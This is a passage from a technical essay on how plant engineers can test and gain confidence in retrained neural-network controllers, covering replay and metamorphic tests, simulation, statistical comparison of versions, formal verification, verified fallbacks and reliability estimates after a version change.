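To turn such a relation into a unit test, the team took a recorded situation with two chillers running, changed the number to one and left every other input alone. They then compared the change in predicted energy with the expected change. Another test started with chillers set to 42°F and moved the setpoint half a degree up or down. An MPC engineer makes much the same check by looking at the sign and size of a gain. A neural network has no single gain to inspect, so the team had to measure its response in one situation after another.

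### One score for a few dozen relations

The team eventually had a few dozen relations and a large set of automatically generated tests, too many to review one by one. It combined them into a single score:

score = average over relations of [average over records of |predicted change − expected change| ÷ n]

Here n is a scaling factor that keeps relations with large values from dominating the score. For most relations, n was the standard deviation of the expected trend. For energy, which varied mostly with the weather, the team chose a constant by hand. A lower score is better.

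Suppose raising a setpoint should cut power by 6 kilowatts and n is 5. A model that predicts a cut of 4 kilowatts has a scaled error of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and one that ignores the setpoint has a scaled error of 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2. The second model might still have the lower ordinary prediction error.

Luo and colleagues say this score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. They do not say whether each daily refit had to pass an automatic check on the score or was deployed as a routine update to a design that had already passed. Most of their published comparisons are between network designs, but one includes a model labelled "prod_04-05_data", which suggests that they also compared models trained on different data.

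The team also used the score to guide the model's design. They cut the measurements available to the model from 176 to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, which the team accepted in exchange for a model that responded properly to actions.

An average can still hide a regression, as these invented figures show:

| Relation tested | Incumbent's error | Candidate's error |
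|---|---|---|
| Chiller setpoint and energy | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Number of chillers and energy | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Pump flow and energy | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Average score | 0.40 | 0.37 |

The candidate has the better score, but its error for the pumps has doubled. A plant could guard against this by also setting a maximum error for each relation. It would have to keep the expected values up to date, since cleaning a chiller changes its energy use.

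### What the savings were measured on

The team calculated the savings of about 9 and 13 percent by comparing the learned and rule-based controllers at similar outdoor temperatures and building loads. It left out the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. It had also tuned the rule-based controller beforehand, so the savings against an average chiller plant might have been larger.

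Because the model was retrained daily, these figures combine results from successive versions. At one site, cumulative savings grew during the trial. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model may have improved with more data, but that software fixes or autumn weather may also have helped. The weather explanation is plausible because the controller saved more when the weather was cool and the load was low.

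The team did not test model variants against one another on the live plants. It says this was infeasible because each variant would have had to run long enough to meet a range of weather and loads while the equipment was changing. Adding one more controller to the rotation would have cut each controller's time from about 45 days to 30. So the trials show that a plant can save energy with a controller that is retrained daily, but not that daily retraining saved more than weekly retraining or none. The team also had no accurate simulator of the plants. It proposed using simulation to check model changes in future, and some of its members had begun building a simulator by 2022.

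### The ENEOS controller after its shutdown

Yokogawa's accounts of the ENEOS controller differ on whether it changed in 2022. The controller first ran the column for 35 days, until 21 February 2022, when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. In a joint announcement with ENEOS Materials, Yokogawa (2023) stated that the same control model could remain in use even after the plant was modified during the shutdown. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), in *Smart control, real impact*, also report that the model resumed operation without retraining. But in its customer story, Yokogawa says that a new version with "even higher stability" began operating in April 2022, after engineers had modified the model using its operating record and ENEOS's data analyses.

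Both statements may be true. The old model may have worked when the plant restarted, before the engineers replaced it with a better one. Or they may have adjusted the model without retraining it, and Yokogawa may still have considered it the same model. Either way, the April controller counts as a new version here because its behaviour had changed.

If the revised version took over in April, the following year of stable running in the long field test, through a 40°C range of outdoor temperatures, is good evidence for that version but much weaker evidence that the original could have coped with the modified plant. The claim that the original could cope comes from Yokogawa, its subsidiary KBC, ENEOS and a professor at the institute that helped develop the algorithm, all of whom have an interest in it. Control Global's 2026 report of more than four years without model-related problems doesn't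 settle the question, because it omits how many versions ran in that time.

The dates also suggest that the revised version went through a shorter review than the original, which ran in advisory mode for six months. The new version started in April, 39 to 68 days after the 35-day run ended, so there was no time for another six months of advisory operation. The column was also shut down for part of that period. The plant may have tested the new version in other ways, but neither company has described any.

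Yokogawa has a shorter set of checks for a newly generated model. According to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yokogawa's team applies the model to historical records and live data, and the plant's technical staff then confirm that it connects correctly to the safety and alarm systems. A plant could repeat these checks within a few weeks, but they would not show how the column responds when the new version controls it.

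Training is quick, as the algorithm needs only about 30 learning trials on a simulator. Gathering the data may take much longer, since Donepudi and colleagues report building the simulator from two years of process history. After a major modification, a column would need to run for two years to produce as much data on its new behaviour. This gives a plant a practical reason to keep a controller that still works, and Donepudi and colleagues present not having to retrain after every operational change as an advantage.

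The Yokkaichi staff are nevertheless building another version, and they told Yokogawa that they can return to the current one if the new one fails. They can also stop the learned controller and go back to conventional control. During the first 35 days, nervous operators phoned to ask whether they could do that, because the controller was moving the valves in ways they had never considered. Operators might call again if a new version moves the valves differently, even if it holds the column level more tightly.

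## What can tests and proofs show about the new version?

Engineers can find many regressions before the candidate operates the plant. As with ordinary software, it makes sense to start with the tests that need the least time and equipment, and save the more demanding ones for candidates that pass. For a controller, the order is roughly replay of logged states, checks on the direction and size of responses, simulation of whole scenarios, and runs on real control hardware.

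### Replaying the log

In a replay, engineers feed recorded measurements to both versions and compare the actions. A year of the basin's log contains about 35,000 decisions, one every fifteen minutes, which an ordinary computer can probably replay in minutes. The engineers then examine the largest disagreements by hand. If the candidate chose an oxygen target of 0.8 milligrams per litre on a cold night when the incumbent chose 2.1, they should find out why.

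It helps to replay the current controller first and check that its actions match its own log. If they don't, the test software may be preparing the inputs differently from the live system. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such a fault can go unnoticed. The software used to test V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that predicts how video scenes continue, had been averaging blank entries into the model's scores. Fixing this changed the outcome of 11 of 506 tests, but overall accuracy only moved from 48.3 to 48.5 percent. Huo, Wan and colleagues found the fault by reading the code.

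A replay catches wrong units, missing inputs, forbidden setpoints and sudden jumps. It could easily miss the unstable gain in the earlier one-measurement example, and it covers only conditions the plant has already operated under.

### Checking the direction and size of responses

The next tests, which software testers call metamorphic tests, change one input and check how the output changes. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output, only how a given change in the input should affect it (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*).

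For the basin, an engineer might take a recorded state, raise the ammonia reading from 2.0 to 2.5 milligrams per litre and change nothing else. The oxygen target should rise, by perhaps 0.05 to 0.4. If it falls, the candidate has probably learned the relation backwards. If it doesn't change, the candidate may not be using the ammonia reading, and if it jumps by 1.0, the candidate may respond strongly enough to make the basin oscillate.

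These tests cover only the relations that engineers know and write down, and those relations have exceptions. For example, a target already at its upper limit of 2.5 can't rise further. Changing one input alone can also create a state that never occurs, such as a storm inflow with undiluted sewage, where a strange answer may not matter. These single-step checks can also miss the same kind of instability that a replay misses.

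### Simulating fixed scenarios

Closed-loop simulation comes next because it shows how each version handles the consequences of its own actions. The scenarios should include past upsets, especially those the current version handled well, because the new version could regress on them.

A test suite that engineers collect while debugging one controller may be poor at finding another's faults. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most methods for testing learned policies tailor their cases to the policy under test. The paper proposes running a large pool of cases with several different policies, then keeping a varied set that is difficult but solvable. The basin's engineers could use rejected versions from earlier training runs as those policies.

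Engineers can also search for scenarios in which the new version fails. Mazouni and colleagues describe genetic algorithms that alter and combine the most promising test scenarios, keep the best results and repeat until the computing budget runs out. Engineers should then run the current version on the failing scenarios to see which failures are new.

Scenarios should vary conditions that stayed constant during training, because testing only the training conditions could give badly misleading results. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned controller for a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and drives on. On dry asphalt, from one starting condition, the controller had succeeded 90.11 percent of the time. In 1,152 simulated trials with varied weather, starting states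 and other settings, only 16.9 percent met the acceptance criteria. That drop probably overstates the effect of weather and starting state, because the trials also varied the speed and heading at which the controller switches between phases of the turn.

A simulation misses whatever the simulator leaves out. If it has no sticking valves or foaming tanks, the candidate's behaviour with them remains unknown.

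### Running on real control hardware

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the candidate runs on the same type of control computer that the plant uses and sends setpoints over a real network to real base-layer controllers, while a simulator supplies the instrument readings. This test can expose a calculation that finishes too late, a setpoint that gets rounded in transmission, a jump when control is transferred, or a fallback that fails to start when the connection drops.

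Tests on industrial controller hardware normally run in real time, so forty two-day storms would take 80 days on one test rig. It would be more sensible to test a few short cases, such as a handover, a lost connection and a failed probe. If only the weights have changed, the results will probably be close to the incumbent's, so new runtime software or a larger network is a better reason to repeat the tests. Using real hardware also doesn't correct errors in the simulator, such as a wrong response to oxygen.

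### When the simulator is out of date

The plant change that prompts retraining can also make the simulator wrong. Engineers fitted the basin's simulator to the old diffusers. If ammonia now responds 30 percent more strongly to each change in the oxygen target, a candidate controller that reacts too strongly could hold ammonia steady in the simulator but make it oscillate in the basin.

The engineers therefore have to revalidate the simulator before they use it to test the candidate. They would refit it to records from the new diffusers and check it against separate weeks of data in which the oxygen target changed. They would then run the incumbent in the refitted simulator for one of those weeks and check that the simulated ammonia follows the recorded ammonia.

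They also need to rerun the incumbent's old tests on the new simulator. Comparing the candidate's scores on the new simulator with the incumbent's scores on the old one would mix the effect of changing the controller with the effect of changing the simulator. A change to the test setup alone can have a large effect. When Huo and colleagues deliberately changed how their test software scored V-JEPA 2, the outcome of 214 of the 506 tests changed, although the model's weights stayed the same.

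A simulator may be accurate for some quantities and not others. When Chandra Shekar and colleagues compared their simulator with an instrumented Mini Cooper, the change in heading, the sideslip and the yaw rate relative to speed matched, but the measures of force and roll did not. If the basin's simulator predicts ammonia well and blower power badly, the engineers can use the pass marks for ammonia and judge power some other way.

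In the first few months, the engineers may have too few records from the new diffusers to fit a simulator well. They could then repeat each scenario at other plausible strengths of response, as in the illustrative change plan, though this might lead them to reject some good candidates.

### Two hundred scenarios

Suppose the basin's suite has 200 simulated scenarios. The incumbent passes 190 and the candidate passes 194, so the pass rate rises from 95 to 97 percent. But a scenario-by-scenario comparison shows that the candidate fails some scenarios the incumbent passed.

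| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 185 | 5 |
| Incumbent fails | 9 | 1 |

The candidate fixes nine old failures and breaks five scenarios that used to pass, but the average shows only the net gain of four. When Huo and colleagues deliberately changed the scoring, accuracy rose by 2.6 points although 114 tests got worse and 100 got better. The number of tests with a correct majority verdict fell from 228 to 226, but accuracy could still rise because more tests became inconclusive and dropped out of the calculation.

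Matching the results also gives a better test of whether the candidate is really an improvement. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, identifies McNemar's test as the one for comparing two trained models on the same cases. It ignores the 186 scenarios on which the versions agree. If neither version were better overall, each of the other 14 would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a coin. The chance of at least nine heads in 14 tosses is 3,473 in 16,384. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven result the other way gives

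p = 2 × 3,473 / 16,384 ≈ 0.42

A split at least as uneven as nine to five would occur by chance about 42 percent of the time. A split of twelve to two would have been much stronger evidence (p ≈ 0.013).

Small gains on validation data often disappear on fresh data. Sunaryono simulated, mostly with classification models, the common practice of accepting any update that scores higher on validation data. Depending on the collection of data sets, 12.5 to 25.6 percent of the accepted updates were no better than the old model on fresh data. For gains of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38 to 64 percent. These figures come from choosing among many candidate updates, so a plant that trains only one should have less of this problem.

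McNemar's test assumes that the scenarios are independent samples of what the plant will face, an assumption that ten versions of the same storm violate. Partly for this reason, *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026), a study of simulated humanoid robots, reports counts of gains and losses without significance levels.

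### Which regressions should block a release?

If the simulation is deterministic, the five regressions don't need a significance test, because the candidate will fail those scenarios every time. Suppose that in four of them it uses slightly too much power, and in the fifth it breaches the ammonia limit after a probe fails. That breach should block the release regardless of the average, because the nine fixes don't prevent it and the incumbent, which is still available, handles that scenario. The pass rate also weights all scenarios equally, although some are more common or more serious than others.

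Keeping the incumbent isn't safe either if the nine old failures include ammonia breaches. The engineers might add a rule that switches to a fixed oxygen target when the probe fails, then test the candidate with that rule as a new version. If they can't remove the regression, reviewers could still decide to accept it in return for fixing the old failures, but they should review the failed scenario first and make the decision explicit.

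A strict rule can also block good candidates by chance. If random noise in the simulations gives a sound candidate a 1 percent chance of failing each of the 200 scenarios, and the failures are independent, it has about an 87 percent chance of failing at least one. The engineers should decide in advance how to handle such failures, for instance by running a failed scenario another 50 times and applying the same noise to both versions in each run.

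If engineers release a candidate unless they find statistically significant harm, a small or noisy test makes release easier. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares this rule with a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any loss is within a set tolerance. In the paper's example, an update lowers the true score by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. Engineers would release this update 56 percent of the time under the first rule and less than 0.1 percent of the time under the non-inferiority test.

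The gap can be even larger when engineers check many groups of cases, such as storms, cold weather and failed instruments. Zhang and colleagues simulated 32 groups, including one in which the update performed slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. The update passed the harm-detection test in 99.7 percent of trials, because the usual correction for testing many groups made harm harder to detect. It passed the non-inferiority test in 2.6 percent. The non-inferiority guarantee covers the groups' average scores, so engineers would still need to check individual safety scenarios.

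The stricter test needs a lot of data. In digit-recognition experiments, Zhang and colleagues' procedure kept the old model every time, even when an update improved average accuracy, because there were too few test cases to rule out a loss in every group.

### Requiring the candidate to beat a lower bound

Researchers in reinforcement learning apply similar reasoning to a controller's overall performance and call it safe policy improvement. In its basic form, a plant deploys the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its performance is at least as high as the incumbent's performance. With matched tests, engineers can calculate the bound on the difference:

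lower bound = average improvement − 1.645 × standard error

The factor 1.645 gives about 95 percent confidence. Each fix counts as +1, each regression as −1 and each unchanged result as 0. Over the 200 scenarios, the average improvement is 4/200, or 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.019. The lower bound is about −0.011, so the candidate could plausibly be one percentage point worse, and the incumbent stays in control. With 800 scenarios and the same proportions, the bound would be about +0.005 and the candidate would qualify. Both calculations count the broken probe scenario like any other, so this rule must be applied in addition to the one for safety regressions.

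Safe policy improvement becomes harder when there is no simulator and engineers must estimate the candidate's performance from the incumbent's logs. One standard method gives more weight to days when the incumbent happened to act as the candidate would have. At each decision, it multiplies the day's weight by

probability that the candidate chooses the logged action ÷ probability that the incumbent chose it

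The basin's controller makes 96 decisions a day, so each day's weight is the product of 96 ratios. That product would be about 9,400 if every ratio were 1.1, and about 0.00004 if every ratio were 0.9. A few days would dominate the estimate, and the confidence bound would probably be too wide to justify releasing anything. If the incumbent always responds to a given state in the same way, the method also can't evaluate a candidate that would respond differently.

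Li and colleagues mention another method, baseline bootstrapping, whose guarantees rest on different assumptions from theirs. The new policy keeps to the incumbent's behaviour wherever the log has too few examples of an alternative. This suits systems with a limited number of distinct states that recur often. With dozens of continuously varying measurements, the same state hardly ever recurs, so engineers have to decide which states are similar enough to count together, and the guarantee depends on that judgement.

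### Repairing a controller without breaking what works

Statistical tests can miss failures in states that nobody sampled. Formal verification can cover every state in a region by bounding everything the controller and plant could do from those states. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) used formal verification to protect a controller's existing successes during an update.

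Lu and colleagues' main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. A small neural network takes the distance and heading as inputs and outputs a turning angle. They divided the possible starting states into 2,000 regions. The verifier proved that the controller succeeded from every state in 141 regions. Sampling found failures in 896, and the remaining 963 had neither a known failure nor a proof.

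The repair algorithm selects a failing region and makes small random changes to the network's weights. It usually keeps changes that improve performance there, and sometimes keeps one that worsens it to avoid getting stuck. It also tests 100 sampled starting states in each protected region and rejects any change that makes one of them fail. After the repairs, the verifier checks all the regions again. This final check provides the guarantee, since a region can pass all 100 samples and still contain a starting state that fails.

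The algorithm repaired 730 of the 896 failing regions, meaning that all 100 samples in each now succeeded. The number of proven regions rose from 141 to 173, and none lost its proof. The same search without protection also repaired 730 regions, but nine proven regions lost their proofs.

Protection hindered repair more in the other example, a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. The protected search repaired 123 of 523 failing regions and preserved all 366 proven ones. The unprotected search repaired 189 but lost 29 of the proven regions. The protected search left 410 failing regions instead of the expected 400, apparently because about ten regions that had passed every sample without being proven began to fail. The algorithm had not protected them at the start because it protects only regions with a proof.

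This example is much smaller than a plant with dozens of inputs. The verifier took an average of 233 seconds per region, so one pass over the vehicle's 2,000 regions took about 130 hours of processor time. Luo and colleagues' cooling model used 50 measurements. Even splitting the range of each in half would create 2⁵⁰ regions, or about a thousand trillion, and one pass at the same speed would take about 8 billion processor-years. Most of those combinations of measurements would never occur in a real plant, and a cleverer method could skip them, but faster computers alone won't make checking them all practical.

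The verifier also needs equations for the plant. Lu and colleagues had them for the vehicle and assumed negligible measurement noise. The equations for an aeration basin only approximate what the bacteria do, so a proof about the model might not hold for the basin.

### Preserving recorded successes exactly

Li and colleagues freeze the existing controller and add small corrective skills instead of retraining it. Each skill has an entry rule, based on current observations, for when it may act. They fit the rule so that the skill stays off in every state recorded in a stored set of successful runs. Before admitting the skill, they replay current successful cases with it installed and check that every run comes out exactly the same.

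Both versions start a stored run in the same state. As long as their states match, the entry rule is off, so they take the same action, and a deterministic simulator moves them to the same next state. The two runs are therefore identical to the end.

That guarantee covers only the stored runs. Li and colleagues tested other cases on two simulated humanoid robots, each performing two motions. After two updates per motion, the robots recovered from 62 more of the 192 disturbances withheld from training, and still handled all those that the original controllers had. The withheld disturbances were small variations on the training ones, so the results are little evidence of how the robots would handle very different disturbances. When the researchers repeated one experiment twice with different random seeds, the second update did not go ahead either time.

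When Li and colleagues refitted the entry rules without requiring them to preserve the stored runs, the robots recovered from 33 additional disturbances. But they no longer recovered from 11 that they had handled before, and eight of the protected cases no longer finished successfully.

The robots' entry rules take 95 or 321 numbers as input, so the method can handle more inputs than most plant controllers have. But it assumes that a run can be repeated exactly, which engineers could guarantee only in a simulator, because a real basin never receives exactly the same inflow twice. The method also assumes that the plant stays the same between updates. It might suit operators who want to add a better response to storms, but the stored runs would lose their value once the diffusers had changed.

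### Reusing an old proof

Most verification of neural networks concerns a single decision, proving that the output obeys some rule for every input within certain ranges. For example, engineers might prove that the basin's oxygen target is at least 1.5 whenever ammonia is between 3 and 4 milligrams per litre. After an update, they can sometimes reuse part of the old proof.

Suppose the controller is as simple as

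oxygen target = 0.9 + *w* × ammonia

with *w* = 0.30. The lowest target in the range occurs at an ammonia concentration of 3, where it is 1.8. A proof for every *w* between 0.25 and 0.35 would use the worst case, 0.9 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.65, and the rule would still hold. If retraining changes *w* to 0.27, the engineers need no new proof. If it changes *w* to 0.18, the lowest target is 1.44 and the rule fails.

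*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) applies this idea to whole networks by giving each weight an interval. Wider intervals allow larger updates but loosen the calculated bounds. If the bounds become too loose, they no longer prove the rule. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reuses the ranges that the old proof established for each layer. If the updated layers keep their outputs within those ranges, the old conclusion still holds.

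*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) uses the old network's proof to guide a new proof of the same rule for the updated network. The verifier calculates rough bounds on the network's output. If these are too loose to prove the rule, it splits the problem into two cases, according to whether a particular neuron is active, and tries again. For the updated network, it starts with the splits that worked before. This made verification 2.4 times as fast on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS-XU, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Both versions must have the same architecture. If the old splits suit the new network badly, verification takes longer, but the proof is still valid.

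All these methods save work only if the update is small. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that when an update changes a network's behaviour substantially, many old results no longer apply. Retraining from random weights will usually change the weights far too much for the interval method. To reuse the proofs, engineers would have to adjust the current controller's weights slightly instead, which brings back the risk of forgetting.

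In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate the permitted changes before retraining. They find a region of weights in which the network provably meets a requirement, and they move any update that falls outside the region back into it. They tested this on image and text tasks, where the requirement was a minimum average accuracy on earlier tasks. An update could therefore meet the requirement and still break individual cases, as in the 200 scenarios.

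Engineers can also use differential verification, which *Reference-Tail Trust* (2026) describes as bounding the difference between two networks. For the basin, it might prove that the two versions' oxygen targets never differ by more than 0.2 within a given range of conditions. That would limit how much any single decision could change, but it would not prove the candidate stable. A useful update may also need to differ by more than 0.2 under some conditions.

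Verifiers already handle classifiers of handwritten digits that read 784 pixels, usually by considering small changes around one image, so dozens of inputs aren't the main obstacle to proofs about single decisions. A plant could plausibly do the same around a few hundred recorded states, for example to prove that no reading within the instruments' error could make the candidate choose a low oxygen target when ammonia is high. Proving that ammonia stays below its limit throughout a storm is much harder, because the proof has to include the plant and follow it through many decisions. Lu and colleagues did this for a controller with two inputs.

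### Retraining behind a verified fallback

Engineers do not need to prove anything about the learned controller if they can prove enough about a simpler one. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller runs the plant while a monitor checks each proposed action. If an action could take the plant to a state where a simple, verified fallback might not keep it safe, the monitor blocks the action and switches control to the fallback.

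*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds retraining. While the fallback has control, the neural controller keeps running in shadow mode, and software retrains it by penalising actions that the monitor would have blocked. Control returns to the neural controller when the plant is far enough from danger.

They tested this on a simulated rover that has to reach a target among obstacles, using 32 distance sensors as well as its position, heading and speed. The fallback brakes to a stop, then turns and moves off in a safe direction. It took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and those takeovers gave the neural controller about 71,000 updates. The researchers then tested several saved versions of the controller without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting points.

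| Updates | Runs with an unsafe action | Runs out of time | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

The final version was much better, but partway through, after 20,000 updates, more runs ran out of time than at the start and the average reward was lower. Simplex can keep the plant safe while such a version is in control, but the plant may still perform worse than it did under the previous version. Each return from the fallback can also put a new, untested version in control, so operators who care about performance would still want a regression test before the handover.

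A second experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas, with a fallback that turned off the insulin pump. The researchers deliberately trained the neural controller poorly at the start. It proposed an unsafe dose in all 1,000 test runs before any updates and in none after 61 updates.

The basin's fallback could be a fixed oxygen target of 2.5. Suppose that under this target ammonia can rise by at most 0.8 milligrams per litre before it falls, and that one more decision by the learned controller can add at most 0.2. If the permit limit is 5, the monitor must switch to the fallback by the time ammonia reaches 5 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 4.0. This threshold stays valid no matter how often the engineers retrain the controller. But if the food factory's discharge increases the maximum rise under the fallback from 0.8 to 1.3, the threshold has to fall to 3.5, and the engineers need to verify the fallback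 again.

Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers can observe the plant's complete state and that the monitor can predict the next step. A rover's braking distance is easy to calculate from its speed, but the basin has no instrument that directly measures how active its ammonia-consuming bacteria are. A toxic discharge could slow the bacteria for days, and even the maximum oxygen target might not keep ammonia below the limit during that time. Most process plants would probably have to rely on a fallback that operators trust from experience, without a formal proof.

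## How much of the old version's record counts for the new one?

Operators mostly learn to trust a controller by watching it run for months without trouble. After retraining, the basin's engineers have a year of operating records for the incumbent and none for the candidate. They could treat the candidate as the same controller and keep the whole record, or treat it as new and start from zero. Software reliability researchers have developed methods for counting part of the record. How much counts depends mostly on how sure the engineers are that the candidate is no worse than the incumbent, and even small doubts reduce the amount greatly.

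### What a clean record can show

Suppose a failure is an hour in which ammonia exceeds the permit limit, and a controller has the same probability p of failing in every hour, whatever happened in the hour before. The chance of n clean hours in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long clean run unlikely, so the engineers can reject any p for which this chance is below 5 percent. The largest p they can't reject satisfies

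(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n independent trials without failure, the 95 percent upper bound p on the failure probability satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n.

After a month (720 hours) without a failure, the bound is 3/720, or one failure in 240 hours, so the engineers still can't rule out that the controller fails every ten days on average. If they retrain every month, no version runs long enough to improve that bound with its own record.

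| Retraining interval | Clean hours per version | Failure rate that 95 percent confidence can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 8,760 | One in about four months |
| Quarter | 2,190 | One in about a month |
| Month | 720 | One in ten days |
| Day | 24 | One in about eight hours |

The daily row applies to the cooling controller of Luo and colleagues, because each version ran for about a day. At the other extreme, if a single version of the ENEOS controller had run for four years without failure, the bound would be one failure in about 16 months. Retraining less often therefore gives stronger evidence about the version in use, although that version may fit the plant less well each year.

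Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a clean run is likely to continue. For someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate, they calculate that after a clean period t₀ the chance of a further clean period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one clean month, a version has only an even chance of another. It would need nine clean months before the chance of another reached 90 percent, and a plant that retrains monthly never keeps a version that long.

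### Adding confidence that the new version is no worse

Engineers usually start with an opinion of the new version, because they know how the old one performed and have some reason to think the new one is at least as good. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much that belief adds to confidence in the new version. One of their examples is an emergency system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. It acts only when something goes wrong, so they measure its reliability by the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly arriving demand.

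Call the old system A and the new one B. The confidence that B is no worse is

c = P(pfd_B ≤ pfd_A)

Suppose first that the engineers know A's pfd exactly, and call it p_A. With probability c, B's pfd is at most p_A. With probability 1 − c, B is worse, and since the engineers have no information about how much worse, the most cautious assumption is that it fails every time. The expected pfd of B then satisfies

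E[pfd_B] ≤ c·p_A + (1 − c)·1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c

If p_A is 0.001 and c is 0.9, the bound is 0.1009, of which 0.1 comes from the 10 percent doubt about B. The bound would still be 0.1 if A never failed, so even an excellent record for the old version can't make up for doubt about the new one.

In practice nobody knows p_A exactly, so Littlewood and colleagues let the engineers state a probability α, their doubt, that A's pfd is above p_A. If A's pfd is at most p_A and B is no worse than A, then B's pfd is also at most p_A. The probability that both conditions hold is at least c − α, which replaces c in the bound. With 1 percent doubt about A, the bound becomes 1 − (0.9 − 0.01) × 0.999, or about 0.11.

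Failure-free tests of the new version reduce this figure quickly. The table gives the worst-case expected pfd for p_A = 0.001 and α = 0.01. Most entries come from Littlewood and colleagues. The row for c = 0.5 and the value for c = 0.99 with no tests were calculated from their formula.

| Confidence c | No tests | 10 clean tests | 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.028 | 0.0013 |
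| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.0051 | 0.00104 |
| 0.99 | 0.021 | 0.0017 | 0.00101 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.00135 | 0.0010 |

Ten tests help so much because a version that fails on every demand can't pass any of them. After ten clean tests, the worst case is a version that fails on about 10 percent of demands, which has a 37 percent chance of passing all ten. For c = 0.9, the probability that B is this bad falls from 11 percent before the tests to about 4 percent after them.

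The table also shows that raising c from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the worst case by two-thirds or more with few tests, but makes almost no difference after a thousand clean tests.

No number of clean tests brings the worst case below 0.001. The engineers have said only that A's pfd is probably no higher than p_A and that B is probably no worse than A. Both statements would still be true if A and B both had a pfd of exactly 0.001. To get below 0.001, the engineers need a stronger claim about A, the old system. For example, if they were 50 percent confident that A had no faults, the worst case for c = 0.9 would fall to 0.000037 after 10,000 clean tests. Such a claim might be reasonable for a simple trip circuit, but it would be hard to defend for a neural network that controls a tank of living bacteria.

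### Why the old version's odds can mislead

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible pfd before testing, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and colleagues prove that reusing the old version's distribution as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even when engineers are certain that the new version is no worse. This can happen even though the reused prior gives the new version no credit for any improvement.

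For example, suppose the old version's pfd is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1. If the engineers use these odds for the new version and it passes 50 tests, they can practically rule out 0.1, because a version that bad would pass all 50 only about once in 200 tries. The expected pfd falls to 0.0015.

But suppose retraining would have improved a bad old version's pfd from 0.1 to 0.02 and left a good one's at 0.001. The new version is then certainly no worse than the old one. Yet a version with a pfd of 0.02 passes 50 tests 36 percent of the time, so the engineers can't rule it out, and the correct expected pfd is 0.0063. The shortcut understates the risk by a factor of four because a mediocre version is much more likely than a terrible one to pass many tests.

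Even after long tests, the worst-case estimate can remain higher than the one obtained by applying the old system's distribution directly to the new system. In one of the paper's examples, the old system's average probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 0.001, and the engineers are certain that the new system is no worse. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case expected pfd is 0.000026, while using the old distribution directly would give about 0.000009.

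### What a small doubt costs

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply the same approach to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, and count a thoroughly retrained machine-learning component as a change of version. They ask how many miles without a fatality would give 95 percent confidence that a car's fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The 3/n rule gives 275 million miles. If the engineers are already 90 percent confident that the old version is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the requirement falls to 69 million.

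Once the old version has driven 69 million miles, how far the new version must drive depends on how confident the engineers are that it is no worse than the old one. If they are certain, it needs no miles of its own. If they are 99 percent confident, it needs about 19 million miles, and if they are 80 percent confident, about 170 million.

These results depend almost entirely on the distance multiplied by the target rate, so they convert easily to a plant's operating hours. Suppose the basin's target is at most one failure in 1,000 hours, and the engineers start 90 percent confident that the incumbent fails less than once in 100,000 hours. That is a very strong belief about a learned controller, but it keeps the comparison the same. The incumbent would need about 750 clean hours. The candidate would then need none if the engineers' confidence was 100 percent, about 210 if it was 99 percent,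 and about 1,900 if it was 80 percent. A plant that retrains every 720 hours could complete 210 hours before the next retraining, but not 1,900.

At 80 percent confidence, the new version needs more testing than the old one did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the engineers had a strong reason to trust the old version's design, but trust the new one only by comparison with the old. If the engineers have equally good evidence for the new version's design, they should include it in the calculation.

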